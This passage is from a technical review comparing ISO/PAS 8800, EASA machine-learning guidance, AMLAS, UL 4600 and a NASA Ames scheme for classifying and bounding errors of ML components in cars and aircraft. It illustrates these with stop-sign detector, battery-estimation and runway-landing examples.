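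Some faults had no effect for much of the discharge. The inputs lie between 0 and 1, and the computer stores each as a fraction multiplied by a power of two. Bit 11 helps encode that power. Forcing it to 1 doesn't change an input of 0.6, where it is already 1, but turns an input of 0.4, where it is 0, into 1.6. When this bit was stuck at 1 in the voltage input, large errors appeared only once the charge had fallen below about 44%, so a test that stopped at half charge would have missed the fault.

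The battery study also complicates the division between faults and insufficiencies. A stuck bit is a hardware fault, but how badly it affects the estimate depends on what the network has learned. Engineers can check the inputs before they reach the network. A range check would catch 1.6 but would miss some stuck bits, such as when forcing bit 10 to 0 turns 0.8 into 0.05. Engineers could also train the network on faulty data to make it more robust, which Skoglund and colleagues plan to investigate.

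The experiment shows that the network is sensitive to corrupted inputs, but not how dangerous the resulting errors are. It compares the network's estimates from corrupted data with its estimates from clean data, not with the true charge. Squaring the differences also removes their sign, so the results do not separate dangerous underestimates from overestimates. The data cover only discharging, although the main hazard arises during charging. Skoglund and colleagues have not yet tested the monitor. In their general design, it receives the same input signals as the network, so a fault in the voltage signal could cause errors in both. A separate voltage measurement for the monitor would avoid this.

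### Who supplies the error rates?

Werling and colleagues object that ISO/PAS 8800 starts too late. Engineers who use it need error rates for the AI component that have already been derived from the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle. ISO 21448 calls for breaking down the risk this way in highly automated cars but is vague about how to do it.

The objection comes from experience with BMW's first "Level 3" system, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h while the driver looks away from the road. With simpler driver assistance, the driver can correct most errors, so a manufacturer may be able to accept one lane-keeping failure every 1,000 hours and check that rate on the road. A Level 3 car has to be much more reliable, and checking this by road-testing the finished car would take a large fleet many years.

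BMW's framework works upwards from the components instead. In a simplified example, three sensors watch for pedestrians, and the car brakes if at least two detect one. In 1,000 encounters, the sensors miss the pedestrian 0, 1 and 2 times. Allowing for the small sample, Werling and colleagues estimate their failure probabilities as 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002. The chance that at least two fail together is

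*p*₁*p*₂ + *p*₁*p*₃ + *p*₂*p*₃ − 2*p*₁*p*₂*p*₃ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁵.

To reach the same estimate by testing only the complete system, they would need about 100,000 successful stops, 100 times as many encounters.

The saving depends on the sensors failing independently, which Werling and colleagues assume only for a first analysis. If fog blinded two of the sensors in one encounter in 10,000, it would add 10⁻⁴ to the failure probability, about nine times the original estimate. Engineers therefore have to trace causes before combining error rates, because a shared trigger such as fog matters more than the individual rates.

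The gap is deliberate, since ISO/PAS 8800 leaves hazard analysis to the vehicle-level standards, but users still need a method. *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements* (Shahbeigi, Hawkins, Burton and colleagues, 2025) gives a worked example. It concerns a car that keeps to the centre of its lane on a US highway, where the probability of leaving its safe area must be below 10⁻⁸ per hour. The paper derives a perception requirement from this limit. The car's estimated sideways position may be wrong by more than 0.66 m for at most 143 frames in a row, with a failure probability of 4.7 × 10⁻⁹ per hour. The resulting requirements for the model are an accuracy of at least 0.889, a recall above 0.910 and a precision above 0.995.

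The step from 143 frames to a required accuracy is the weakest. Errors tend to persist, so Shahbeigi and colleagues let the probability of a bad frame grow by 5% with each frame. They calculate that the initial probability must be below 0.027, an accuracy of 0.973, to keep the chance of 143 bad frames in a row below 6 × 10⁻¹⁰. Multiplying 143 terms, each 1.05 times the one before, reproduces this figure. But the terms exceed 1 after about 75 frames, which is impossible for a probability. If they are capped at 1, the initial probability could be as high as 0.24, an accuracy of 0.76. The final requirement of 0.889 falls between the two accuracies. Shahbeigi and colleagues say that they balanced the calculation against other safeguards and test results, but they do not show how.

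The position requirement limits the mean *squared* error to 0.66 m, but squared error is measured in square metres. A limit of 0.66 m² would allow a typical error of 0.81 m, more than the stated 0.66 m.

These problems look fixable, and the case study shows that engineers can connect a vehicle-level limit to requirements on a model. It also shows that error rates stop being useful when a particular input makes the model fail every time, as fog does in output 2. Shahbeigi and colleagues say that developers must eliminate such a failure before release, because a probability cannot bound it.

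Abbaspour and colleagues propose to close the gap by repeated testing. A team sets requirements for the component, estimates the resulting risk and compares it with a vehicle-level target, such as one undesired event per million kilometres. If the risk is too high, the team tightens the requirements and tests again. Road testing would be slow, because showing that rate with 95% confidence takes about three million kilometres without an event, and a substantial change to the model could mean starting again. Simulation can supply much of the distance if it reproduces the relevant triggers.

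Werling and colleagues' objection therefore still largely holds. A team can derive the error rates, but it has to supply its own method, and following ISO/PAS 8800 will not show whether the rates are correct.

### The revision

ISO marked the 2024 specification for revision on 10 February 2026. It also lists two abandoned preliminary projects for a two-part version of the specification. The two projects it registered in October, Part 1 on definitions and Part 2 on general requirements, are for full International Standards instead. According to ISO, Part 2 will include a safety lifecycle for any kind of AI, and later parts can add detail for particular methods such as machine learning. Both projects are at stage 20.00, which means only that the committee has added them to its work programme.

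An early draft of ISO/PAS 8800, which Simkin (2021) presented in slides, listed three causes: functional insufficiencies, classic systematic faults and random hardware faults. The 2024 scope also lists three sources, but they are output insufficiencies and errors, which come one step later in the causal chain. ISO's scope for the new series covers all of them with a single term, "AI errors".

The single term is convenient if it has the broad meaning Hawkins gives it. If Part 1 defines it more narrowly, as an error of the trained model, a label changed by a flipped bit could fall outside the series, and only ISO 26262 would cover it. Until the definition is available, a safety case that uses the term should cite the 2024 edition and record the cause of each error separately.

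Worked examples may follow in a technical report, ISO/AWI TR 25016, from the ISO working group on AI safety for road vehicles. The project page of DIN, the German standards body, lists 2 June 2026 as the start of work on the report (*Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases*, 2026).

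## Relate each output to failure conditions and the operating domain (EASA)

A team that follows ISO/PAS 8800 must work out for itself how to derive an error rate for the model from the acceptable risk for the vehicle. Aviation engineers have long had a procedure for the first part of this derivation. They assess what happens to the aircraft when one of its functions stops or goes wrong, and the severity of that effect sets the permitted probability of the failure. EASA's machine-learning guidance keeps this procedure and adds steps for converting a model's measured errors into probabilities that can be used in it.

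### Failure conditions

The procedure starts with a *functional hazard assessment*. Engineers list the aircraft's functions and the *failure conditions* for each one. A function may be lost or behave wrongly, with or without the crew knowing. They then rate each failure condition by its effect on the aircraft and the people in it. A minor failure condition gives the crew slightly more work. A major one significantly reduces safety margins, a hazardous one reduces them further, and a catastrophic one can destroy the aircraft.

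For large aeroplanes, EASA's general guidance on system safety allows a major failure condition an average probability of about 10⁻⁵ per flight hour, a hazardous one 10⁻⁷ and a catastrophic one 10⁻⁹. For minor ones it gives 10⁻³ as a reference value, which applicants need not demonstrate. Light aircraft are allowed higher probabilities. The severity of the failure condition also sets a *development assurance level*, normally from D for minor to A for catastrophic, which determines how strict the development process must be.

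A landing aid from the Swiss company Daedalean illustrates how ML outputs fit into this scheme. *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues, 2021) analyses it as part of a joint project with the US Federal Aviation Administration. One neural network finds the runway in images from a forward-facing camera, and another works out the runway's geometry in a cropped image. Conventional software then calculates the aircraft's position relative to the runway, smooths the result over successive frames and shows the pilot how far the aircraft is from the correct glide path. Balduzzi and colleagues rated the failure conditions for this advisory version and, as an example, for a version that lands the aircraft without a pilot.

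| Failure condition | Advice to a pilot | Autonomous landing |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance lost, with a warning | Minor | Minor |
| Guidance lost, without a warning | Minor | Hazardous |
| Guidance wrong, with a warning | Minor | Minor |
| Guidance wrong, without a warning | Major | Catastrophic |
| Monitoring lost | Major | Catastrophic |

The network could produce the same wrong position in all four cases of wrong guidance. The rating depends on who uses the output and whether anything reveals the error. In the autonomous version, a warning reduces the failure condition from catastrophic to minor, because the aircraft can abandon the approach or land by another method. Losing the monitor is rated as severely as the worst error it is meant to detect.

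The advisory ratings assume daylight and good weather, so a pilot who loses the guidance can look out of the window. The ratings would be harder to defend if pilots came to rely on the display and looked out less.

Starting from the aircraft's failure conditions also identifies dangerous outputs that a test of the network would miss. On the second test flight, the system gave slightly inaccurate guidance because its runway database contained incorrect data. Balduzzi and colleagues classified this as "guidance wrong, without a warning", since nobody had yet built the monitor. They did not need to decide whether the network's own output was accurate, or expected in the NASA Ames sense.

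The rating can determine whether a product is eligible for approval. Balduzzi and colleagues assign the guidance function level C in the advisory version and level A in the autonomous one. EASA's concept paper says that, until the agency has more experience, it will accept only ML components with no items at level A or B, which rules out the autonomous version. The advisory version qualifies at level C, but EASA's discussion of the same system supposes that it can contribute to failure conditions up to hazardous, which would normally call for level B and make it ineligible. The advisory version's eligibility may therefore depend less on the network's test results than on whether a pilot would notice a plausible but wrong glide path.

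### What is in force

The general rules on aircraft certification and system safety currently apply to machine learning, and EASA considers them valid for AI as long as new means of compliance fill the gaps. None of EASA's texts on machine learning is binding by itself yet. For the first products, EASA expects to set special conditions project by project, drawing on the concept paper. An applicant may therefore have to follow parts of the paper long before it becomes regulation.

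The concept paper describes its objectives as usable but not definitive. Issue 2 covers AI that assists a person and AI that works with a person as a team, and leaves more autonomous systems to later issues. Proposed Issue 03 could change the categories described here, so a team starting work now should compare it with Issue 2.

EASA wrote its notice of proposed amendment, NPA 2025-07, in response to the part of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act that sets requirements for high-risk systems. The notice covers the aviation domains named in the Act, and EASA hopes to extend its framework to other domains later.

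EASA expects industry to supply much of the technical detail. For example, it says that the parameters of a component's operating domain should come from relevant industry standards. A joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE, two bodies that write aviation standards, has been drafting a process standard for machine learning, which SAE numbers ARP6983 and EUROCAE numbers ED-324. In March 2024, EASA described this standard as "under work" and planned to complete its own means of compliance as this and other standards progressed. A safety case that cites ARP6983/ED-324 should state whether it used a draft or a published edition, because a draft carries no more authority than the concept paper.

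### Two domains and several kinds of input

EASA uses two terms where car engineers often use one. The *operational domain* (OD) is the set of conditions under which the whole AI-based system should work. The *operational design domain* (ODD) is the corresponding set for the ML component. The ODD can include parameters that mean little for the aircraft as a whole, such as the brightness and contrast of the camera image. Its ranges are normally no wider than those of the OD.

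If an input lies outside the ODD but inside the OD, the system must still perform its task, so another function must take over from the model. Outside the OD, the system cannot perform its task, and EASA expects monitoring, alerts and procedures that keep the operation safe. The distinction would be useful for cars too. If a stop-sign detector's own domain excluded dense fog but the car's domain allowed it, the car would need another way to detect stop signs.

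EASA sorts inputs within and around the ODD into largely the same categories as Kaakai and colleagues do. The landing examples in the table draw on Balduzzi and colleagues' data where possible, but those for infeasible corner cases, outliers, novelties and inliers are invented.

| Input | EASA's definition | Landing example | What the developers should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Inside the ODD and none of the special cases below | A common glide slope, close to the runway's centreline | Define it |
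| Edge case | Rare on one parameter | The sun more than 70° above the horizon | Identify it and test the model's stability |
| Corner case | Rare on each of at least two parameters | A steep approach from far to one side | Identify it and test the model's stability |
| Infeasible corner case | A corner case outside the intended function | A steep sideways approach that the designers have excluded | Define it as outside the ODD |
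| Outlier | Outside the range of at least one parameter | A night approach | Detect it in operation and respond |
| Novelty | Apparently inside the ODD, but outside it once described with a missing parameter | Dirt on the lens, if no parameter covers the lens | Detect it, analyse it and revise the ODD |
| Inlier | Wrongly inside the ODD because of a data-handling error | An altitude in metres recorded as feet | Find it and remove it from the data |

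Monitoring the boundary of the operating domain is simple when the inputs are a few numbers, because a program can check, for example, whether the altitude is within its permitted range. Conditions such as "daytime" or "good weather" are harder to check in an image. For images, EASA suggests an *out-of-distribution* detector, which looks for inputs unlike the training data. Daedalean's system includes one.

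However, an input can differ from the training data and still be inside the ODD. Balduzzi and colleagues found that they had to collect more images of runways in deserts. A desert runway on a clear day is inside the domain unless the designers exclude deserts, yet an out-of-distribution detector might flag it. Conversely, if the training data included some images taken at dusk, the detector might not flag a landing at dusk, even though it is outside a daytime domain. The system therefore needs to check the domain's parameters as well as use the detector.

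Novelties are the hardest inputs to monitor, for the reason Kaakai and colleagues gave. EASA still asks developers to detect them, and allows developers to add a novelty to the ODD after analysis. This is a sensible way to learn from novelties that someone has noticed, but it gives little protection on the first flight where a given novelty occurs.

### Failure modes of the ML component

EASA defines these categories of input but does not list the ways an output can be wrong. Applicants have to write their own taxonomy of failures and work out how the system could detect each one. They also have to choose metrics that let them estimate the probability of every failure mode relevant to the safety assessment.

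Balduzzi and colleagues use five categories for the landing system:

- a false positive, in which the system tracks something that is not a runway;
- a false negative, in which it misses the target runway completely;
- an interruption, in which it loses a runway temporarily;
- a late acquisition, in which it starts tracking a runway only after too long a delay;
- incorrect guidance, in which it tracks the right runway but reports a wrong position.

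These failures concern the system's behaviour over time rather than the network's output on a single image. The requirements are also defined over time, for example as false positives per flight hour or the probability of missing a visible runway for more than a set number of seconds. Late acquisition is a separate category, and the NASA Ames scheme has no equivalent.

The rest of the system limits some of the network's errors. The software compares each detection with a database of runways, so a false positive can occur only near a real runway. A false positive also stops mattering once someone has selected a runway for landing. An engineer who knew only the network's false-positive rate would therefore overestimate the danger.

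The system reports an uncertainty with each position, and Balduzzi and colleagues also count guidance as incorrect if the actual error is larger than that uncertainty can justify. A 20 m error may be tolerable if the system reports a large uncertainty, because the monitor can then withhold the position. The same position would pass the monitor if the reported uncertainty were only 2 m.

For the landing example, EASA suggests using precision and recall to measure runway detection, and an overlap measure to choose between models that draw boxes around the runway. None of these metrics is a probability per flight hour, so the engineers still have to convert them into one.

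### Error rates and failure rates

Conventional safety assessments treat only hardware failures as random. Engineers estimate each part's hourly failure rate and combine the rates. They normally don't assign a failure rate to software. Instead, they rely on a strict development process to keep the risk of mistakes acceptably low, and on the system's architecture to contain any that remain.

A learned model fits neither treatment. Its developers know that it still makes errors, so a strict process alone cannot justify treating it as correct. But it doesn't fail at random either, since the same image normally produces the same error. The randomness comes from which images the aircraft encounters. An error rate of 1% therefore describes the model on a particular mix of runways, weather and approach angles. If an operator moves the aircraft from Florida to a desert, the rate may change even though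 nothing on board has changed.

EASA asks engineers who rely on duplication to check that items meant to be independent have uncorrelated errors, because two copies of one model make the same errors.

The conversion is still worth attempting, for the same reason as BMW's component tests. Flight testing alone would take about 300,000 hours without an event to show, with 95% confidence, an event rate no higher than 10⁻⁵ per hour.

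### From missed frames to lost guidance

EASA outlines one possible method in nine steps. Engineers describe the component's inputs and outputs, list its failure modes and choose metrics. They convert the measured errors into probabilities, add a margin for unseen data and calculate how later processing changes the result. Finally, they study where the errors are worst and derive safety requirements.

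The landing system can illustrate the middle steps. Balduzzi and colleagues' fault tree for "guidance lost, without a warning" includes consecutive misses by the network as one cause. This failure condition occurred during the first test flight, when the system temporarily lost its function on two approaches and had no monitor to warn the pilot. The calculation below uses invented figures.

Suppose the network misses the runway in 0.8% of the test images. This is the *in-sample error*, *E*ᵢₙ, which EASA defines as the error on data used during development. The error in operation is the *out-of-sample error*, *E*ₒᵤₜ, and the difference between them is the *generalization gap*. Engineers cannot measure the gap in advance, but they can bound it. For test images that played no part in training, one standard bound is Hoeffding's inequality:

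*E*ₒᵤₜ ≤ *E*ᵢₙ + √( ln(1/δ) / 2*n* ),

where *n* is the number of independent test images and δ is the accepted chance that the bound is wrong. With δ at 1%, a margin of 0.2 percentage points requires about 576,000 images. A method that takes advantage of the low error rate would need only about 13,000. Either way, the engineers would then use a miss rate of 1%.

Hundreds of images from one approach are nearly copies of each other, so they are not independent. The number of approaches is a better guide to how much evidence the team has. The bound also fails if the team tries many models on the same test images and keeps the best. Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024) warn in the EASA and Daedalean report *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* that teams must control such comparisons carefully. They also require engineers to show that the guarantee still holds when the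 model moves from the development computer to the one on the aircraft.

Next comes the later processing. Suppose an approach lasts three minutes, the camera takes 10 frames a second, and the guidance stops after five misses in a row. The probability of a miss in any frame is *p* = 0.01, and *q* is the probability of a miss when the previous frame was also a miss. If nothing earlier than the previous frame matters, the expected number of losses per approach is

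*N* × *p* × (1 − *q*) × *q*⁴,

where *N* is the number of frames, here 1,800. The term *p*(1 − *q*) is the rate at which runs of misses begin, and *q*⁴ is the share of them that reach five frames. The last column multiplies the result by 0.01, on the assumption that a monitor fails to report one loss in a hundred.

| Chance that a miss follows a miss | Losses of guidance per approach | Losses without a warning |
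|---|---|---|
| 0.01 (independent frames) | 1.8 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.8 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 0.1 | 1.6 × 10⁻³ | 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 0.5 | 0.56 | 5.6 × 10⁻³ |
| 0.8 | 1.5 | 1.5 × 10⁻² |

Assuming one approach per flight hour, these are also rates per flight hour. Losing the runway without a warning is classed as hazardous in the autonomous version, and the limit for hazardous failures in large aeroplanes is 10⁻⁷ per flight hour. Only the row with independent frames meets this limit. The network misses 1% of frames in every row, so a test that reports only this percentage cannot show whether a system almost never loses the runway or loses it on most approaches.

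Like Pai, Balduzzi and colleagues recognize that successive frames are not independent, and measure how long the network's errors persist. A team could also skip *q* and count interruptions directly on recorded approaches. This would be more convincing than the formula, which will give the wrong result if glare hides the runway for several seconds at a time. The monitor needs the same scrutiny, because glare could disable both it and the network if they share a camera.

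### Small errors in position

Wrong guidance needs a different calculation, because the size of the error matters. EASA distinguishes two sources of uncertainty. *Aleatory* uncertainty is randomness in the data, such as sensor noise, and cannot be eliminated. EASA asks engineers to assess its effects on the whole system and to allow for them conservatively. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, such as a type of runway absent from the training set. More data can reduce it, and EASA addresses it through its requirements on data and training.

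Daedalean's system runs several networks trained from different initial values. Each network predicts the aleatory uncertainty of its own output, and the system treats disagreement between the networks as a sign of epistemic uncertainty. To check the estimates, Balduzzi and colleagues divided each actual error by the predicted standard deviation. If the estimates are right, the results should follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

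They did so approximately, and the combined networks tended to overestimate their uncertainty, which is usually safer than underestimating it. But the fit was worst for the most extreme errors, and the validation data showed a small bias, mostly from runways the networks had not seen in training.

Only extreme errors matter here. Suppose the predicted standard deviation for the glide path is 0.1° and an error above 0.5° is dangerous. If errors are normally distributed, one that large occurs in about 6 frames in 10 million. If a new runway adds a constant bias of 0.1°, the rate rises more than 50-fold, to about 3 in 100,000. Smoothing over successive frames reduces random noise but does not remove the bias.

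*Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) describes a later design that also assumes normally distributed errors and reports an uncertainty for each feature it detects. The assumption is convenient for training, but a safety assessment that applies it to rare errors needs separate evidence about those errors.

### Objections to the conversion

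In a footnote to the steps on failure modes, EASA acknowledges that relating probability in machine learning to safety analysis is "challenging" and needs further investigation. The footnote cites a 2021 white paper from DEEL, a working group on certification. When Issue 2 appeared, EASA expected MLEAP, a European research project on approving machine-learning applications, to help refine the method.

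The bound on unseen data holds only on average over all inputs, so it has the same weakness as the 95% limit for stop signs. EASA acknowledges this and says engineers should take it into account. Its main remedy is for them to look for regions of the ODD with unusually high errors, then limit the system's use there or change its architecture.

That remedy works only where there are data. Balduzzi and colleagues divided the range of position parameters into 1,000 cells and found that about 700 contained at least one image. The empty cells were positions too dangerous to fly just to collect images, such as a steep approach from far to one side. An aircraft that strays into one of them is already in danger, and wrong guidance could do more harm there than on a normal approach. Synthetic images can fill the cells, but the engineers then have to show that the network treats synthetic and real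 images alike.

The data should fill every cell and also match how often each condition occurs in operation. Balduzzi and colleagues describe the second requirement as stronger and leave it to a production-level analysis. They concede that their dataset, collected for a research project of moderate scope, is incomplete.

EASA also calls for checks to continue after approval. Applicants have to decide in advance which data to record in service, and set thresholds that would show when a design assumption no longer holds. For the landing system, EASA suggests comparing the system's guidance with satellite positioning and, where an airport has one, with the radio-based instrument landing system. This would test the error rate on the runways that pilots use. It is better suited to frequent errors than to rare ones, because a fleet flying 100,000 hours a year would average one event a year at a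 rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour, but one every 10,000 years at 10⁻⁹ per hour.

The conversion therefore looks workable for minor failure conditions, and perhaps for major ones, if the team tests whole approaches and reports the results by region. For hazardous and catastrophic conditions, whether it works depends almost entirely on assumptions about successive frames, extreme errors and the independence of the monitor. This is consistent with EASA's initial refusal to accept ML at levels A and B.

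## Classify the same eight outputs under all five documents

Because the five documents sort outputs by different properties, two teams using different documents may give the same output different names but do the same work, or give it the same name but do different work. Classifying the eight stop-sign outputs under all five documents helps tell these cases apart.

In the table, T marks a classification that follows from a document's wording or from a published application of it, and I marks an inference. The AMLAS column uses the three limits from the stop-sign example. EASA's *guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* leaves applicants to list output failures themselves, so some names in the last column come from Balduzzi and colleagues' landing system.

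| Output | NASA Ames | UL 4600 | AMLAS | ISO/PAS 8800 | EASA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Sign missed in one frame | With error; no mode if the car still stops (T) | Missed object (T) | One of the misses that the 95% limit permits (T) | Output insufficiency, probably harmless (I) | Brief interruption; no failure condition if tracking bridges it (I) |
| 2. Sign missed in permitted fog | With error; expected or unexpected (I) | Missed object (T) | Breach, if the limit applies to each sign (I) | Output insufficiency triggered by fog (T) | False negative inside the domain (T) |
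| 3. Tree reported as a sign | With error; a mode if the braking is hazardous (T) | False detection (T) | Counts against the 1% limit (T) | Output insufficiency, a "ghost" object (T) | False positive (T) |
| 4. Sign placed 1.5 m off | Failed; a mode only beyond the safety threshold (T) | Inaccurate position, with no set limit (I) | Breach of the 1.2 m limit (T) | Output insufficiency, if the model caused it (I) | Wrong position; severity depends on the effect and any warning (I) |
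| 5. Real sign on a lorry | Accurate and hazardous (T) | Correct, unless the ontology separates signs that do not apply (I) | False or correct, depending on the lorry's lane (I) | Insufficiency of specification (I) | Novelty, if no parameter covers signs on vehicles (I) |
| 6. Foreign sign, wrong label | With error; neither clearly expected nor unexpected (I) | Object outside the ontology (T) | Broken assumption about the environment (T) | Output insufficiency outside the defined input space (I) | Outlier (T) |
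| 7. Correct but late | No category (T) | Timing problem (T) | Breach of a real-time requirement, if there is one (T) | Latency, under ISO 21448 (T) | Late acquisition (T) |
| 8. Wrong label from a bit flip | With error, whatever the cause (I) | Hardware fault (T) | Erroneous output for the log (I) | AI error from a random hardware failure (T) | Hardware failure with its own failure rate (I) |

### Cells that need judgement

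Whether output 1 is harmless depends partly on which frame the detector misses. Hawkins and colleagues suggest ignoring short gaps only for objects the system has already identified. If the detector misses the first frame in which it could have found the sign, the object database has no track to continue. At 30 mph and 10 frames a second, the car then detects the sign about 1.3 m later than it could have, which should rarely matter.

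Output 2 breaches the 95% limit under AMLAS if the limit applies to each sign, but perhaps not if it applies to all frames together. Hawkins derives the limit from the acceptable probability of missing any single sign, so applying it sign by sign seems closer to its purpose. The separate fog requirement sets a minimum score over many images, so one missed sign would not be enough to show a breach.

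The AMLAS cell for output 6 applies only if the engineers wrote down which signs the car was expected to encounter. In Hawkins's example, the car drives on UK roads, but the roughly 52,000 images came from Germany, so the developers removed images of signs that do not apply in the UK. This makes sense for training, but the discarded images could have shown how the detector responds to foreign signs, so a team in this position should keep them as a separate test set.

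How output 8 is classified depends on what counts as the component. Smith and colleagues define a learned component as software, so a damaged memory cell lies outside it, although the component still outputs the wrong label. Hawkins and colleagues include the computing hardware, and their erroneous behaviour log covers wrong outputs from any cause. But they expect engineers to predict the log's entries mainly by testing the model, which would not normally reveal a random bit flip.

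### Published mappings

Published comparisons of these documents match topics and process steps, not kinds of error, so they can confirm only parts of the table. The most detailed is in *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems* (SCSC, 2022), which maps AMLAS and an October 2019 draft of UL 4600 to a third list of objectives, and so links the two indirectly.

SCSC matches both AMLAS and UL 4600 to its objective on non-functional requirements, where it places timing (output 7), and to its objective on tolerating wrong outputs. For output 8, it matches only UL 4600 to its objectives on software and hardware misbehaviour. This agrees with the table, where AMLAS has no category specific to hardware faults. However, SCSC mostly gives examples of matching objectives instead of complete lists, so a missing match is only weak evidence that a document doesn't cover the topic.

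SCSC also compared its objectives with a body of knowledge from the York programme that produced AMLAS. The body of knowledge separates deviations in sensing, understanding, deciding and acting from deviations in the ML itself. Output 5 would presumably be a deviation in understanding or deciding, because the detector read the sign on the lorry correctly. SCSC maps all these kinds of deviation to the same eight objectives, so its mapping would not distinguish one kind from another.

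Hawkins's stop-sign example comes closest to a mapping between AMLAS and ISO/PAS 8800. For each phase, it lists requirements from ISO/PAS 8800 and meets many of them with steps like those in AMLAS. The same three limits apply under both documents, so a team would test outputs 1 to 4 much the same way under either. The two columns differ mainly because ISO/PAS 8800 also requires a team to identify the cause. Hawkins leaves hardware failures and faults in the execution platform for others to address, so the example can't be used to check output 8.

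UL 4600 has its own mapping to ISO 26262, the standard for malfunctions. According to *Organization of machine learning based product development* (2019), the mapping covers only some clauses on hardware development and change management. It supports treating output 8 as a hardware matter in both documents but does not help classify the other seven outputs.

*Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) reviews AMLAS, UL 4600 and EASA's first guidance together, and observes that AMLAS requirements always concern performance and robustness. This helps explain why lateness is easy to overlook at the model stage, though AMLAS also allows other requirements if they affect safety. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) describes AMLAS as focused mainly on development. This is broadly right because, although AMLAS requires monitoring during operation,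 it refers engineers to other guidance for the argument that observed behaviour stays safe.

### Agreements and their exceptions

All five documents place harm at the level of the whole system. The stop-sign example shows why the detector's output alone does not determine whether harm occurs. According to Hawkins, the object database has finite capacity and must merge or discard some objects, so it could lose a correct detection.

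Despite this agreement, a team could follow the NASA Ames scheme, AMLAS and ISO's specification and still have no hazard analysis, because all three rely on one from elsewhere. UL 4600 and EASA's procedure both include a hazard analysis.

The documents also broadly agree that a component error need not be a hazard. Under Smith and colleagues' classification, any kind of output can be harmless, including a failed one, and ISO/PAS 8800 has a subclause on classifying errors by their safety impact. UL 4600 fits this pattern less well. In Haxthausen and colleagues' railway example, a false report about a neighbouring track fails the test even though it is harmless. The developers take its harmlessness into account only later, when they assess risk.

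Fewer of the documents treat misses and false alarms separately. Under UL 4600, developers need both rates, and Balduzzi and colleagues give the two errors separate categories. Hawkins and colleagues also distinguish between errors that a simple count would treat alike. They describe a system that sorts patients with eye disease into four levels of urgency. It classified urgent cases as routine 13 times, while one human specialist did so 20 times. Overall accuracy would not show this difference. Mistaking an urgent case for one that needs only observation is also worse than making the same mistake with a semi-urgent case.

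Smith and colleagues, by contrast, put misses and false alarms in the same modes. Engineers who use their scheme can still set a different safety threshold for each, but nothing in it prompts them to. Hawkins separates the two errors at system level but combines them in the average-precision score. The agreement therefore applies more to the system requirements than to the tests.

Safety thresholds in the NASA Ames scheme and limits in AMLAS both start from the system analysis, but that analysis also needs a level of acceptable risk. Hawkins and colleagues suggest taking this level from an existing system, a standard or the views of stakeholders. EASA's general safety guidance gives a probability for each severity, while developers using UL 4600 define acceptable risk in their own safety case.

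In Hawkins's account, ISO/PAS 8800 also allows an AI safety requirement to trace to a root cause or triggering condition instead of an allocated safety requirement. A team that knows fog causes the detector to miss objects could require a certain number of foggy training images without deriving that number from an accident rate. This seems reasonable for a known problem, but the team would still need a vehicle-level limit to decide whether the retrained detector is good enough.

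### Accurate but hazardous: the sign on the lorry

The NASA Ames scheme gives output 5 its own mode, "expected and accurate", while the other documents attribute the output to something missing from the requirements or the description of the world. Smith and colleagues describe this mode as a case where the supposedly safe operating states overlap with unsafe ones, which means someone has specified too many states as safe. ISO's insufficiency of specification and an invalid requirement under AMLAS describe much the same mistake.

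Under AMLAS, the classification also depends on the lorry's lane. Hawkins's limit on false detections applies to frames with no stop sign on the car's planned path. If the lorry is in the next lane, its sign is beside that path, so the detection counts as false even though the sign is real. If the lorry is directly ahead, its sign is on the path and the limit on missed signs requires the detector to report it, so the requirement is at fault.

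The average-precision score does not distinguish between the two lanes. A person labelling the images would probably draw a box around the lorry's sign in either case, and the score would count the detection as correct. The same output can therefore breach a system-level limit and raise the score that Hawkins uses to represent that limit.

Before anyone has thought of the lorry, teams using different documents would do different work. The NASA Ames pattern has a branch about accurate outputs, which could lead someone to ask when braking for a real sign is dangerous. An AMLAS team that only verifies the detector would have no reason to ask. It might find the problem when validating the requirements in simulation, if the simulation includes a lorry carrying a sign. AMLAS also requires the team to analyse the safety of the model's outputs and report new failure modes to the system's analysts,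 so a careful team could also find the problem that way.

The remedies can differ too. Smith and colleagues' advice to penalize known hazardous conditions in training, applied literally, would teach the detector to ignore stop signs on lorries. But road workers might mount a stop sign on a parked lorry, and the car should obey it. An engineer who treats the problem as a missing requirement might instead make the object database reject signs that move. That seems better, because the database tracks movement and the detector only examines single frames.

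So the conflict is mainly about words once the team knows of the hazard and has chosen where to fix it. Before then, it affects who looks for the hazard and what they change. It could also affect who pays for the new detector, because a supplier whose current one meets every written requirement can reasonably argue that the carmaker should.

### Unseen in validation or outside the domain

Smith and colleagues' "unexpected" outputs can result from inputs within the operating domain. Their example is a pedestrian in dark clothing, which they describe as an edge case and a form of *covariate shift*, meaning that the inputs in operation have a different distribution from those in training. A car that drives at night can meet such a pedestrian without leaving its domain.

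The two distinctions can be combined in four ways:

| Condition | Did validation cover it? | Is it inside the domain? | NASA Ames | EASA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog, with foggy test images | Yes | Yes | Expected | Nominal, or an edge case if rare |
| Fog, with no foggy test images | No | Yes | Unexpected, if nobody foresaw the misses | Nominal, or an edge case if rare |
| Foreign signs, tested and then excluded | Yes | No | Unclear | Outlier |
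| Foreign signs, never considered | No | Apparently | Unexpected | Novelty |

The NASA Ames scheme has no category for the output in the third row. The system requirements exclude foreign signs, so the output is not expected performance, but the testers saw it in validation, so it is not unexpected either.

These two readings of "unexpected" would lead to different work. A team that takes it to mean "outside the domain" might build a monitor to detect when the car leaves its domain. In permitted fog, that monitor would raise no alarm even if the detector missed every sign. A team that takes it to mean "unseen in validation" would collect foggy images. It might also stop worrying about foreign signs after testing a few, although the car would still need a safe response to them.

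### Sensor errors and hostile inputs

Suppose a stop sign has lost part of its paint and the detector reads it as a speed limit sign. Suppose also that someone has painted over the same part of another stop sign to make passing cars misread it, and the camera image is identical. In the NASA Ames scheme, the two outputs fall under the same mode if they are equally hazardous and equally anticipated. Smith and colleagues treat sensor errors and hostile changes to the input as causes within a mode.

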